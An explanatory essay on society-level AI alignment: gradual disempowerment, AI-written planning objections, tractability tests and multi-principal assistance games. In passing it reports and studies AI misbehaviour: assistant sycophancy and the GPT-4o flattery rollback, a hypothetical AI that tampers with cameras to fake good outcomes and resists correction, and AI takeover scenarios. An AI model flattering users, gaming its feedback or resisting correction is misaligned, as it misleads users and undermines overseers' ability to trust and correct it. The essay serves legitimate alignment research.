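# Can Aligning AI with Society Be a Technical Research Program?

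## What society-level alignment means, and what would make it tractable

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Most of it concerns only the relationship between an AI system and its principal, the person or organization the system acts for. The principal might be a traveler asking a chatbot for advice or a company that runs an automated purchasing agent. Researchers usually aim for intent alignment, which means making the system try to do what its principal wants. Because this standard concerns what the system tries to do, an assistant that books the wrong train because the timetable was out of date is still intent-aligned. An assistant that secretly pads the fare is not, even if it books the right train.

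Some researchers consider this target too narrow and want alignment research to cover institutions as well. Institutions are lasting arrangements of rules and roles, such as markets, courts, companies and elections, that shape how people act together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can follow its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's. In its example, a social media user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender system measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue. None of these measures captures the user's wish for connection, even though every system did what it was told.

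Society-level alignment is research that targets collective human control and the behavior of institutions, rather than one principal's satisfaction. Collective human control is people's joint ability to steer, correct and replace the institutions and AI systems that govern them. Voters steer a city council when they elect members who promised more housing, correct it when they appeal against one of its decisions, and replace it at the next election.

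*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even writers who discuss losing control of AI at length seldom define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a group or humanity as a whole can have control. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone may leave them unable to achieve their goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar notion of human agency, which it treats as a matter of degree from 0 to 1. It does not count dependence or temporary delegation as a loss of agency. For example, a city that lets software time its traffic lights still has control of its traffic if it can take the job back.

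### Why obedient AI might not be enough

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument for the wider target. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in the roles that kept institutions responsive to them. Unlike the more familiar scenario in which an AI system seizes power, it requires no sudden jump in AI ability and no visible failure of alignment.

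The argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people have explicit control over them, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, companies need workers and customers, and both need enough consent to keep people participating. Because people can withhold their cooperation, even rulers who cared little for the public have had reasons to keep it healthy, educated and tolerably content.

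AI weakens that dependence. If software can do the work of clerks, analysts and eventually most employees, a company loses little when its staff walk out, and a state that can tax AI companies loses little when its citizens stop earning. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their populations, are a partial precedent. Nobody has to intend this result. Each replacement can make sense on its own because the AI is cheaper or better, but together the replacements make people matter less to the institutions around them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. They think the process could become effectively irreversible.

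Complete success at intent alignment would make AI systems obey the people they serve, but it would not make anyone need the people those systems replaced. A ministry's AI clerks would carry out instructions that human clerks might have refused or leaked. A dismissed worker could use an AI assistant to write excellent letters of protest, but could no longer go on strike.

Critics press hardest on this last step. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, one commenter doubted that the failure was plausible if developers could align individual systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost, and worried more about a few humans using AI to grab power. Another asked how shareholders would ever lose their purchasing power, given that companies run by AI would still pay their owners. A third set out the simple optimistic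 argument behind such doubts, which is that people do not want disasters, so they will ask their assistants what is coming and what to do about it, and the assistants will help them coordinate. The same commenter worried that if people would rather avoid disruption, assistants that satisfy their preferences will not supply the foresight they lack. One co-author agreed that the paper's account of how gradual disempowerment relates to AI takeover needed more work, but could still imagine serious disempowerment even if the critics' assumptions mostly held.

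The main question is whether people with obedient assistants would use them to repair their institutions, and whether they would still have enough leverage to make the repairs last. No one has evidence that settles this. The argument shows that intent alignment does not guarantee collective control, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the loss of control is likely.

### A city consults its residents

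For example, suppose a developer asks a city for permission to build 300 apartments on the site of an old bus depot. Before deciding, the city consults residents, who may know things about the site that the developer and the planning officers do not.

One resident walks her son to school along a footpath that the new building would block. She asks her AI assistant to write the strongest objection it can. The assistant mentions the footpath, then adds traffic, flood risk, heritage and the character of the neighborhood, because planning policy recognizes those as grounds for objection. Hundreds of her neighbors do the same. The developer has its assistant answer every objection in full. The planning office then has its own assistant summarize the several thousand pages by theme. The assistant accurately reports that residents are worried about traffic, flooding and heritage, and lists the footpath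 near the end, among the minor points.

Every assistant obeyed its principal. The resident got a strong letter, the developer got a thorough reply and the office got a faithful summary on time. Yet the report to the council would have read much the same if there had been no footpath, or if the residents had cared about something else. In this sense, the consultation has stopped informing the council's decision. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The city can still decide and intervene, but it has lost one way of sensing what residents care about.

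Two of these three assistants already exist in English planning. *AI-powered nimbyism could make planning system 'grind to a halt'* (Down and Booth, 2025) reports on Objector, a service that scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. Paul Smith's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a case of padding that came to light when an objector accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot had first drafted a letter about the person's own concerns. When the person asked whether it could add anything else, it suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative impact of development, none of which the person had raised. The exchange shows how padding happens, but it is one anecdote, and Smith runs a land development consultancy, so he has an interest in seeing fewer objections.

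On the office's side, Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI to summarize consultation responses. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the British housing ministry (MHCLG), reports that the tool cut the analysis in a first trial from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, and that trials with five more authorities produced efficiency gains of around 90%. Officers still had to check the output. The Greenwich team found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies, and some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few.

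*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions, including British local plan consultations, in which demand on a government service surged and officials or other credible sources blamed AI. In 21 of the cases, the government adopted AI tools of its own in response, much as the planning office does in the example. Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed some consultation responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects moderate so far, and they make no causal claims, partly because some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. They studied the strain on public offices, not whether consultations still reflect what residents think, so the example remains a hypothesis on that point.

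Consultations didn't work well before AI either. In *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, Sanchez (2026) cites a study of 115 California cities in which the people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than their neighbors. An assistant that helps a busy tenant write to the council for the first time may improve the city's picture of its residents. But the effort of writing used to be informative, since a person who spent an evening on a letter probably cared about its contents. In *Drowning in slop*, Freedman (2026) argues that governments built many of their procedures on the assumption that only a small share of the people who could use them would do so. By making text easy to produce, AI removes the effort that limited participation, which has both good and bad effects.

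### Three complaints that people run together

Skeptics often say that society-level alignment is not a real research problem. They can mean at least three things by this, and each needs a different reply.

One complaint, which a good definition would answer, is that nobody has said what would count as success, so nobody could tell whether a project had helped. Several people sympathetic to the subject partly agree. Edelman and colleagues warn that "sociotechnical alignment", a common name for work that brings social factors into alignment, could become an umbrella term that offers little to people making design decisions. Even in the narrower field of military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for exploratory research to produce a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

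Defining society-level alignment would not persuade someone who thinks that progress on it is unlikely. Predicting the day of an earthquake is a well-defined problem, but seismologists still cannot do it. Society-level alignment may be similarly hard, because human control could decline so slowly that nobody notices before it is gone, and researchers cannot rerun a country's history with different AI systems. The natural reply is to produce results, or at least projects that people could start right away. Douglas (2025), one of Kulveit's co-authors, lists several such projects in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. One is to work out how gradual disempowerment would unfold alongside misaligned AI, coups and self-improving AI, and how this depends on the relative speed of each.

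The remaining complaint is that the work is not technical. This is separate from the other complaints, because someone who makes it may have a clear target and expect progress, but through laws, elections and organized pressure. In the city example, Smith's remedies for the flood of AI-written objections include word limits, a duty to declare the use of AI and polls of a representative group of residents. A council could adopt all of them without any AI research. The complaint is also hard to combine with the charge of vagueness, because a person who knows which law would fix a problem must have some idea of what the problem is.

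### Four tests for a technical program

To call a program tractable is to say that steady work on it can be expected to pay off. Four tests make the idea more exact:

1. Researchers state a target, so that others can say what would count as success.
2. They have a measurement that can show failure, meaning that it would come out differently if the work had not succeeded.
3. They have an intervention they can vary, so that they can compare what happens with it and without it.
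4. Their results carry over to new cases: other models, other places, other years.

The complaint about definitions concerns the target. Doubts about progress mainly concern measurement and whether results carry over, and the claim that the work is not technical concerns who can vary the intervention.

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear, is an example of a problem that passes this test. It is an intent-alignment problem because most people who ask a factual question want the right answer. The target is easy to state: an assistant's factual answers should not depend on the opinions its user expresses. To measure sycophancy, researchers ask a question that the assistant answers correctly, express doubt as the user, and count how often the assistant abandons the correct answer. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2023 and found sycophancy in all five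 assistants they examined. The intervention is a change in training. Also in 2023, researchers at Google trained models on extra examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a statement was true, and the models became less sycophantic on prompts that were not in the training data.

Carry-over has been the hard part. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained of constant flattery, which its pre-release checks had missed. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. So even sycophancy, a familiar and clearly defined problem, passes the fourth test only in part, though researchers have learned from the failures what to measure next.

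The bus depot is harder, but researchers could still specify the tests. For a measurement, they could interview a sample of residents about their concerns before any of them opened an assistant, then check whether those concerns appeared in the final report with roughly the right weight. This would be better than counting hours saved, because PlanAI would save the same number of hours whether or not the footpath reached the council. For an intervention, they could borrow from the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, which ask such platforms to prompt users to edit the text for personal relevance and remove anything they do not understand. Researchers could show that prompt to only half the residents. Carry-over would mean finding the same effect in another city with next year's models. Even then, extending the result from planning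 consultations to labor markets or national elections would be a further step.

Researchers disagree about how much of the wider problem anyone could treat this way. Some think it is too vague to work on yet. Others would start with multi-principal assistance, in which one AI system acts for several people whose aims may conflict. Another proposal is to build AI that preserves people's power, meaning the range of goals they can attain. Edelman and colleagues favor co-alignment, which means designing AI systems and the institutions around them together. Another group works on epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true, what others think or what a decision would cause. Others regard the remedy as political and expect more from legislation and organizing than from research. And some think that pluralistic alignment, the existing work on making AI reflect the differing values of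 many people, already addresses the problem.

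## The view that the problem is too vague to work on yet

Few people have published a full argument that society-level alignment is too vague to study. The view mostly appears in short posts and comment threads where AI safety researchers explain why they work on something else. Their reasons combine into an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers have not agreed on a target.
2. Nothing tells a researcher that an idea has failed.
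3. Outcomes depend on the choices of governments, companies and voters, which researchers do not control.
4. AI systems aligned with individual people could do the research better later.

These premises do not all support the same conclusion. A problem without a target is vague, and that vagueness may also explain the missing feedback, since nobody can check for a failure that nobody has described. But researchers' lack of control over governments would slow their work even if the problem were perfectly defined, and the prospect of better researchers later is a reason to wait but does not show that the problem is vague.

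### No agreed target

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, did much to establish the narrow definition of alignment, which covers only intent alignment. In 2018 he said he preferred it to broader definitions because those included many subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need completely different techniques.

Wei Dai, another AI safety researcher, objected that this definition left out problems he considered crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano partly agreed, replying that a definition was a bad way to settle priorities and that he shouldn't have given those reasons. It wasn't obvious to him that alignment mattered more than the problems he had left out, but he still wanted to discuss and solve them separately from alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he kept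 the narrow definition and added that AI could go badly in other ways.

In a later discussion he explained the problem with a popular broad definition of alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work improves outcomes, so nearly all of them would count as alignment researchers, including people who only make models more capable. This is a serious objection to any target that excludes nothing, but it is weaker against the target of collective human control, because plenty of useful AI work leaves people's ability to steer their institutions unchanged or weakens it.

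Even people who know the literature can find the threat hard to pin down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Douglas's list of research ideas, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He wrote that he could not keep in mind a version of the idea that both made sense to him and "matches the claims in the paper", though he allowed that he might be missing something. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours writes in its profile of the problem, *Gradual Disempowerment*, that it is "unclear what the best interventions are", and concludes that more people should do research to find out.

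The same argument for waiting would have applied to intent alignment in 2018, when Christiano called his own definition of it "extremely imprecise." He expected a sharper concept to lie behind it, but warned that this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress.

Parts of the broader goal have also become more precise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares rival mathematical definitions of a person's power. If one situation lets someone do everything another allows and more, every definition ranks it at least as high. The rankings differ when each situation offers something the other lacks. A researcher must then decide how to turn a set of options into a single number, which goals to treat as likely, and how far ahead to look. The comparison covers one person's power and tells us little about a city's, but people can debate these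 three choices without misunderstanding each other.

### Feedback and control over outcomes

Christiano has described his research as alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system and trying to think of a plausible story in which that system ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. For example, if people train an AI by judging videos of the futures it predicts, the AI might find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the videos look better than any real future could. One such story is enough for him to reject the method and look for another. He also expects that researchers can reproduce many of these failures in a laboratory.

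Stories about how a parliament or a market might fail are just as easy to tell, but they rule out much less. Whether a council overlooks a footpath depends on its staff, its next election and the patience of its residents, so an optimist and a pessimist can each tell a believable story. Observation is also slow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Kulveit and colleagues' first two research priorities are to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Researchers who still need to find these things out can't yet tell whether most interventions have failed.

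A member of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave other reasons for doubt when asked whether the group would work on gradual disempowerment. The member thought that people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and act, especially with help from AI, and that the more likely scenarios might be strange rather than bad. It also seemed to them "particularly hard to steer the course of history away from" the scenarios that would be bad. They added that opinions in the group varied and that two colleagues were quite worried.

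The questioner summarized this as the claim that the problem will not be neglected and is not tractable. He or she replied that it is neglected now and important enough to justify the work that might make it tractable. The questioner also thought that foresight would not be enough, because these scenarios result from social dilemmas, in which each party does better by continuing regardless of what the others do.

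Another skeptic asked readers to imagine a small, modestly funded group in 1990 that could foresee the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020, and to consider how much good the head start would have done. It might have done little good, but the group's difficulty would have been a lack of influence, since it knew what it was worried about. Researchers can study a problem without that influence. Epidemiologists found out what smoking does without controlling who smokes. The four tests require an intervention that researchers can vary, which is a much weaker requirement than control over what a country eventually does.

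### Leaving the problem to later AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the plainest argument for waiting. It argues that preventing a seizure of power by AI systems, or by a few people using AI, is urgent because it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. Gradual disempowerment would leave people time to respond after it begins, when they would understand it better than they can today and could use powerful AI against it. The essay concludes that "this all suggests punting work on this".

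Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to research in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. The intelligence curse is the worry that most people will lose power because their labor is no longer valuable. One of his preferred remedies is to give every person an AI adviser aligned with their interests. He says that working out how to align a whole civilization "seems relatively hard" and that such advisers "could study these areas as needed". He says he spent about an hour and a half on the post.

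Douglas wants more people to work on the problem now, but he makes a similar concession about its most ambitious part, a formal theory of how a civilization and its members shape each other. He would like such a theory but suspects that people will need "aligned proto-AGIs to solve this for us", meaning early versions of AI with general human-level ability. He adds that it can't hurt to try in advance.

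Vagueness is a weak reason to wait for AI to take over the research, because the AI will also need a target, and people will need some way to tell whether its answers are any good. Rudolf Laine, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, raised this in reply to Greenblatt. He agreed that the questions were hard, but doubted that automating research by improving scores on machine learning benchmarks would produce "AI that does non-fake work on these questions". Anyone who proposes to hand the problem to AI therefore has a reason to make it clearer first.

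### What researchers could start on

Douglas's list has twelve headings, and he expects that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. The table sorts them by whether someone could design a study that meets the four tests.

| Project | Tests it could meet | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of people and AI working together | All four | Evidence that better teamwork protects people's influence |
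| Effects of AI use on the people who use it | All four | Studies long enough to catch slow changes |
| How agency works inside language models | All four | A link to institutions |
| Simulated societies of AI agents | Target, measurement and intervention | Evidence that results carry over to people |
| AI for mediation, bargaining and group decisions | All four for a single tool | A way to measure the effect on a whole society |
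| Indicators of human influence | Measurement, in part | An intervention, and agreement on what to count |
| Whether property rights and other social foundations would last | Target, in part | Real cases that researchers can vary |
| Historical parallels, such as the decline of the British aristocracy | Target, in part | An intervention, since each history happened once |
| A formal theory of how civilizations and people shape each other | Target, in part | A measurement on any real institution |
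| Interaction with other AI risks; replies to counterarguments; causes besides competition; what a good future would be | None yet | These projects would help to supply a target |

The easiest studies to run mostly have the least to do with institutions. For example, Douglas notes that a language model playing twenty questions may claim to have chosen a secret object when nothing has fixed its answer. A researcher could replay the game from the same point many times and see whether the object changes. This is a good experiment about language models, but it would not show whether people can still influence an institution such as a government ministry.

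Researchers have begun to measure the effects of AI on its users, which are closer to the subject. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It counts a person who follows an assistant's advice as disempowered only if the advice leads to a distorted view of reality, value judgments that are not really the person's own, or actions that do not fit the person's values. The paper connects this to society through competition. If teams of people and AI are more efficient than people alone, they may take over important work even if they distort people's values. The paper treats the outcome described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and pervasive than anything in a single conversation.

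A project can also pass the tests and still be a poor choice. Douglas wants benchmarks for people working with AI because he hopes to prolong the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone. Greenblatt replied that the economy already rewards such work, and that the most effective way to help people do more is probably to improve AI's general abilities, which would also speed up the replacement of people. Douglas granted that this might be right, and a good score on the benchmark would not resolve the question.

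### A theory of agents made of agents

The formal theory that Douglas would leave to later AI already has a small literature. Kulveit calls its subject hierarchical agency in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude. A company is made up of departments, which are made up of people, and treating the company as an agent with its own goals often helps predict its behavior. A crowd in a shopping mall is also made up of people, but treating it as an agent helps little.

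Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that treats groups and their members as the same kind of object, so that it works at every level. The theory should also be able to describe real situations, including ones in which a group gains agency at its members' expense, and its objects should have something like beliefs and goals. He knows of no theory that does all this, and compares this to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood parts of the subject but nobody had put it into mathematics. Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, likewise finds no foundational theory that predicts when a collection of parts will become an agent.

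Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, gives a simple example of what existing theory lacks. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. The standard way to merge them into one agent is to take a weighted average of their preferences. The merged agent then gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or doesn't care who gets it. It cannot represent an agreement to share fairly.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) made some progress with a different approach. It represents an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, where a higher probability also means a stronger preference. To combine agents, it raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to one. An agent's welfare is the average logarithm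 of the probabilities it assigned to the outcomes, and the agent gains from joining the group if this average is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

In the bus depot example, the parents give 70% to apartments with a footpath, 29.9% to no apartments and 0.1% to apartments without a footpath. The developer also gives 70% to apartments with a footpath, but 29.9% to apartments without one and 0.1% to no apartments. With equal weights, the group gives about 95% to apartments with a footpath. Each side's welfare rises from about −0.62 to −0.53, because the group is more likely than either side alone to choose the outcome both rated highest.

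Lee and colleagues prove that when two agents with different probabilities face only two outcomes, such as building or not building, no choice of weights can make one better off without making the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, though some sets of agents are incompatible under any weights. The paper also proves that a simple average of the probabilities, which amounts to picking one member at random to decide for everyone, can never benefit some members without harming others.

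These results meet Kulveit's first requirement, since the group has the same mathematical form as its members. They also suggest that people can develop some of the theory without waiting for later AI. But Lee and colleagues developed the model for parts of a neural network at a single moment. Nobody has tested it on the institutions that Douglas and Kulveit most want to describe, which are those that change what their members want, such as a company that makes its employees more loyal.

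### What could change before help arrives

The argument for waiting assumes that the help will arrive and that people will still be able to use it. David Krueger, another co-author of Kulveit's paper, argued that researchers may not solve alignment, so gradual disempowerment matters even if aligned AI would deal with it. Even an obedient system might offer to build a successor that had only a 90% chance of being aligned but would let its owner beat the competition, and some owners would accept.

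Krueger illustrated the pressure with two teams, each made up of people and AI. Each week, only the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same but requires that its people stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would survive and that its people would lose control.

A critic answered with a different version. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, so that it normally wins half the time. If B spends a month on alignment, it still wins when it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If that month of work succeeds half the time, B wins with its people in charge in 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases. The critic agreed that this was bad, but blamed it on the failure to align AI in the first place, and argued that a team that had solved alignment would give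 up almost no power afterwards. The critic therefore saw the disagreement as being about whether keeping people in charge puts a team at a disadvantage once or indefinitely. This is a fairly precise question, and researchers could start by measuring how much human approval slows down organizations as their AI systems improve.

Greenblatt himself finds it somewhat unclear whether good advisers could arrive before much of the disempowerment has happened. One commenter replied that they would come too late to help. The commenter argued that governments and large companies will use AI better than ordinary people as long as using it well takes skill, and that ordinary people will have lost their leverage by the time it doesn't. Another commenter answered that the powerful are not a single group, and that rivals with strong AI will check one another, as parties and agencies do now.

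Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that personal AI representatives would help a little, but points out that states and corporations are strategic agents too. If a government runs thousands of strong models and a citizen has one weak one, the government's models may persuade the citizen's representative. A co-author was unsure whether even equally strong representatives would be enough, because nobody knows whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that a society whose shared knowledge has already deteriorated may be unable to recognize the problem or coordinate a response.

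Waiting is reasonable when people would notice a change and could reverse it. If a council's AI summaries turn out to omit important objections, the council can go back to reading letters, as long as it still has staff who know how to do that work. Waiting is much riskier when the change removes the staff, knowledge or bargaining power needed to repair the damage later. Governments were already adopting AI in response to the surges of requests that Schmitz and colleagues documented, so some institutions are changing before a theory is available.

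Researchers also lose evidence by waiting. A more capable AI could one day read every letter in a council's archive, but it could not go back and ask the residents what had worried them before AI assistants started writing their letters.

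## First proposal: one assistant that serves many people

In the bus depot example, every resident had a personal assistant and so did the planning office. The council could instead set up a single assistant for the whole neighborhood, which would find out what each resident wants and act for all of them. This is multi-principal assistance. It is the smallest step beyond intent alignment, because the AI still serves its principals but has more of them. Its mathematical theory developed from a model with one person.

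### From one person to many

In an assistance game, an AI helps a person whose goals it must infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on goals that only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for what the goals might be and revises them as it watches the human act. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot these goals and the robot a reason to learn them.

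In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But if the robot saw her do that, it might conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 if the robot understands the hint. In this one-person game, acting against your own preference can be a useful way to communicate, and it hurts nobody.

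For years researchers could solve only very small games of this kind, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant cut a simulated builder's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80%. It also reduced real players' work. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too tall, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall.

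The theory has advanced too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that over many rounds a human and an assistant can efficiently learn to do about 63% as well as the best fixed pair of strategies. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. Both advances still concern one person and one assistant.

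*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to N people. Each person has a private reward function, and the AI tries to maximize some combination of them, usually the sum. The people and the AI no longer share a reward, because each person tries to maximize only their own. A person can now mislead the AI by acting against their own preference, and so gain reward while others lose it.

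### How people gain by misreporting

Suppose the council reserves a strip of land beside the new apartments and asks an AI to choose between a footpath, a playground and a garden. Three residents rate each option from 0 to 10, and the AI picks the option with the highest total. These are their honest ratings:

| | Footpath | Playground | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 8 | 5 |
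| Carla | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 13 |

The playground wins. But if Ana rates the playground 0 instead of 6, its total falls to 13 and the footpath wins with 15. Ana gains 4 points, Ben loses 7 and Carla loses 1. The AI has followed its instructions exactly, but it has chosen an option worth 15 to the residents when one worth 19 was available.

Ben can misreport his ratings too. If he expects Ana to do so, he can rate the playground 10 and the footpath 0, and the playground wins 15 to 14. Each resident's best answer now depends on a guess about everyone else's, and the AI can no longer tell from their ratings what any of them want.

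A better way of combining the ratings would not solve this. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that under any rule that does not use chance and allows at least three outcomes, either one person can dictate the result or someone will sometimes gain by acting strategically. The theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome, so it applies whether an AI reads people's ballots or observes their behavior. Economists call a rule strategyproof, or straightforward, if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

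Adding a lottery to the rule helps only a little. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) extended the result to rules that involve a lottery. The only strategyproof ones are mixtures of rules in which a single person affects the outcome and rules that allow only two outcomes. If the council drew one resident's form from a hat and followed it, nobody would have a reason to lie. But it would choose the playground only a third of the time, and the average total would be 15.7 instead of 19.

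Fickinger and colleagues found that a computer can quickly work out the best way to mislead an AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people who each demonstrate a route across a small grid to an AI that learns from both. The second person did best by showing their true favorite route when the two had overlapping tastes, but did better by exaggerating when their tastes conflicted. Even if this calculation is too complicated for a resident to bother with, her personal assistant could do it for her.

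Chatbot training has the same weakness. Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of labelers, people who compare pairs of answers and say which is better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under an existing training method, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. It also proves that a fully strategyproof method with k labelers achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the welfare that the best policy would achieve.

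### Making a demonstration count

Ana's false rating cost her nothing. Fickinger and colleagues avoid Gibbard's theorem by learning from actions that matter to people in their own right. Each person first does something and lives with the result, and only then does the AI choose. A person now tries to maximize

β × (value of their own action to them) + (expected value of the AI's choice to them),

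where β is the weight they put on the direct results of their own action compared with the AI's choice. To mislead the AI, they have to give up some of that direct value.

The paper proves two conditions under which honesty is always best. If everyone's values are whole numbers from 0 to M, a β greater than M is enough. For other values, β must be greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's favorite option and an option they like less. Honesty is best under these conditions because a person who misleads the AI loses at least βγ and can gain at most M from the AI's choice. Every rule is then straightforward, including rules with many outcomes and no dictator.

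In the example, suppose the council builds temporary versions of all three options and each resident spends a trial period using one of them. The AI then makes the most popular one permanent and breaks ties at random. If everyone uses their favorite, there is a three-way tie, which is worth (10 + 6 + 0)/3, or about 5.3, to Ana. If she used the playground instead, it would win and she would get 6. She would gain about 0.7 from the final choice but lose 4β by spending the trial without her footpath, so she will be honest if β is above 1/6. The general guarantee requires a much larger β, above 3.3, because M is 10 and γ is 3 here.

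That number makes the guarantee hard to use for big decisions. If residents care equally about every year and the winner will stay for 50 years, the trial would have to last about 167 years, although a little over eight years would be enough to keep Ana honest. The method suits decisions that people can try out at nearly full scale, such as the temperature of a shared office.

A smaller β still reduces the incentive to mislead. With three people, three options and the same voting rule, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of possible preferences give a person some reason to mislead when β is 0, compared with a ninth when β is 1. However, in a grid simulation like the earlier one, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

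The burden also has to fall on dishonest people in particular. If a council tried to get sincere responses by charging a fee or making the form longer, it would discourage people who care little. But the burden would be the same for honest and dishonest residents, so those who did respond would have as much reason to exaggerate as before.

Even honest demonstrations can leave out the information the AI most needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people act repeatedly, but carrying out an action only the first time that person chooses it. Since people would rather have good things sooner, they choose the options in order of preference, and the AI learns their full rankings.

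The AI then picks an option at random, favoring those that people ranked highly. The total this method achieves on average is within a factor of C√(M log M) of the best possible total, where M now stands for the number of options and C is a constant. This bound doesn't depend on the number of people, but it becomes about 17 times weaker when the number of options goes from 10 to 1,000.

### When everyone has their own assistant

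Most people who use AI today have their own assistant rather than a shared one. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this arrangement. In a delegation game, several people each hand their decision to an agent, and the agents' choices together determine what happens to everyone. Things can go wrong because an agent fails the person it acts for (a failure of control) or because the agents don't work well together (a failure of cooperation).

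In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a highway and a beach road. A car that has the highway to itself scores 6, and a car that has the beach road to itself scores 2. If both take the highway they score 3 each, and if both take the beach road they score 0. Suppose the passengers value the trips exactly as the cars do. The highway is better for each car whatever the other one does, so both take it. Each car has served its passenger perfectly, but their total is 6, and it would have been 8 if they had split up.

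Sourbut and colleagues measure control and cooperation separately, and divide each into alignment and capability. For control, alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, and capability is how well the agent pursues them. For cooperation, alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are, and capability is how well the agents overcome their differences. They prove that the principals can lose nearly all the welfare they could have had even when every agent has perfect control scores.

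Sourbut and colleagues prove that if every agent serves its principal perfectly and the agents fully overcome their differences, no principal could do better without another doing worse. This does not guarantee the highest total unless everyone wants the same thing. Otherwise, the agents must also give each person's wishes the right weight, so somebody has to decide how much one resident's strong wish counts against another's mild one.

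The measures have practical limits too. In simulations, alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from behavior, because an observer who only sees agents working together cannot tell how well they would do alone. The model also assumes that each person has exactly one agent and takes no action of their own.

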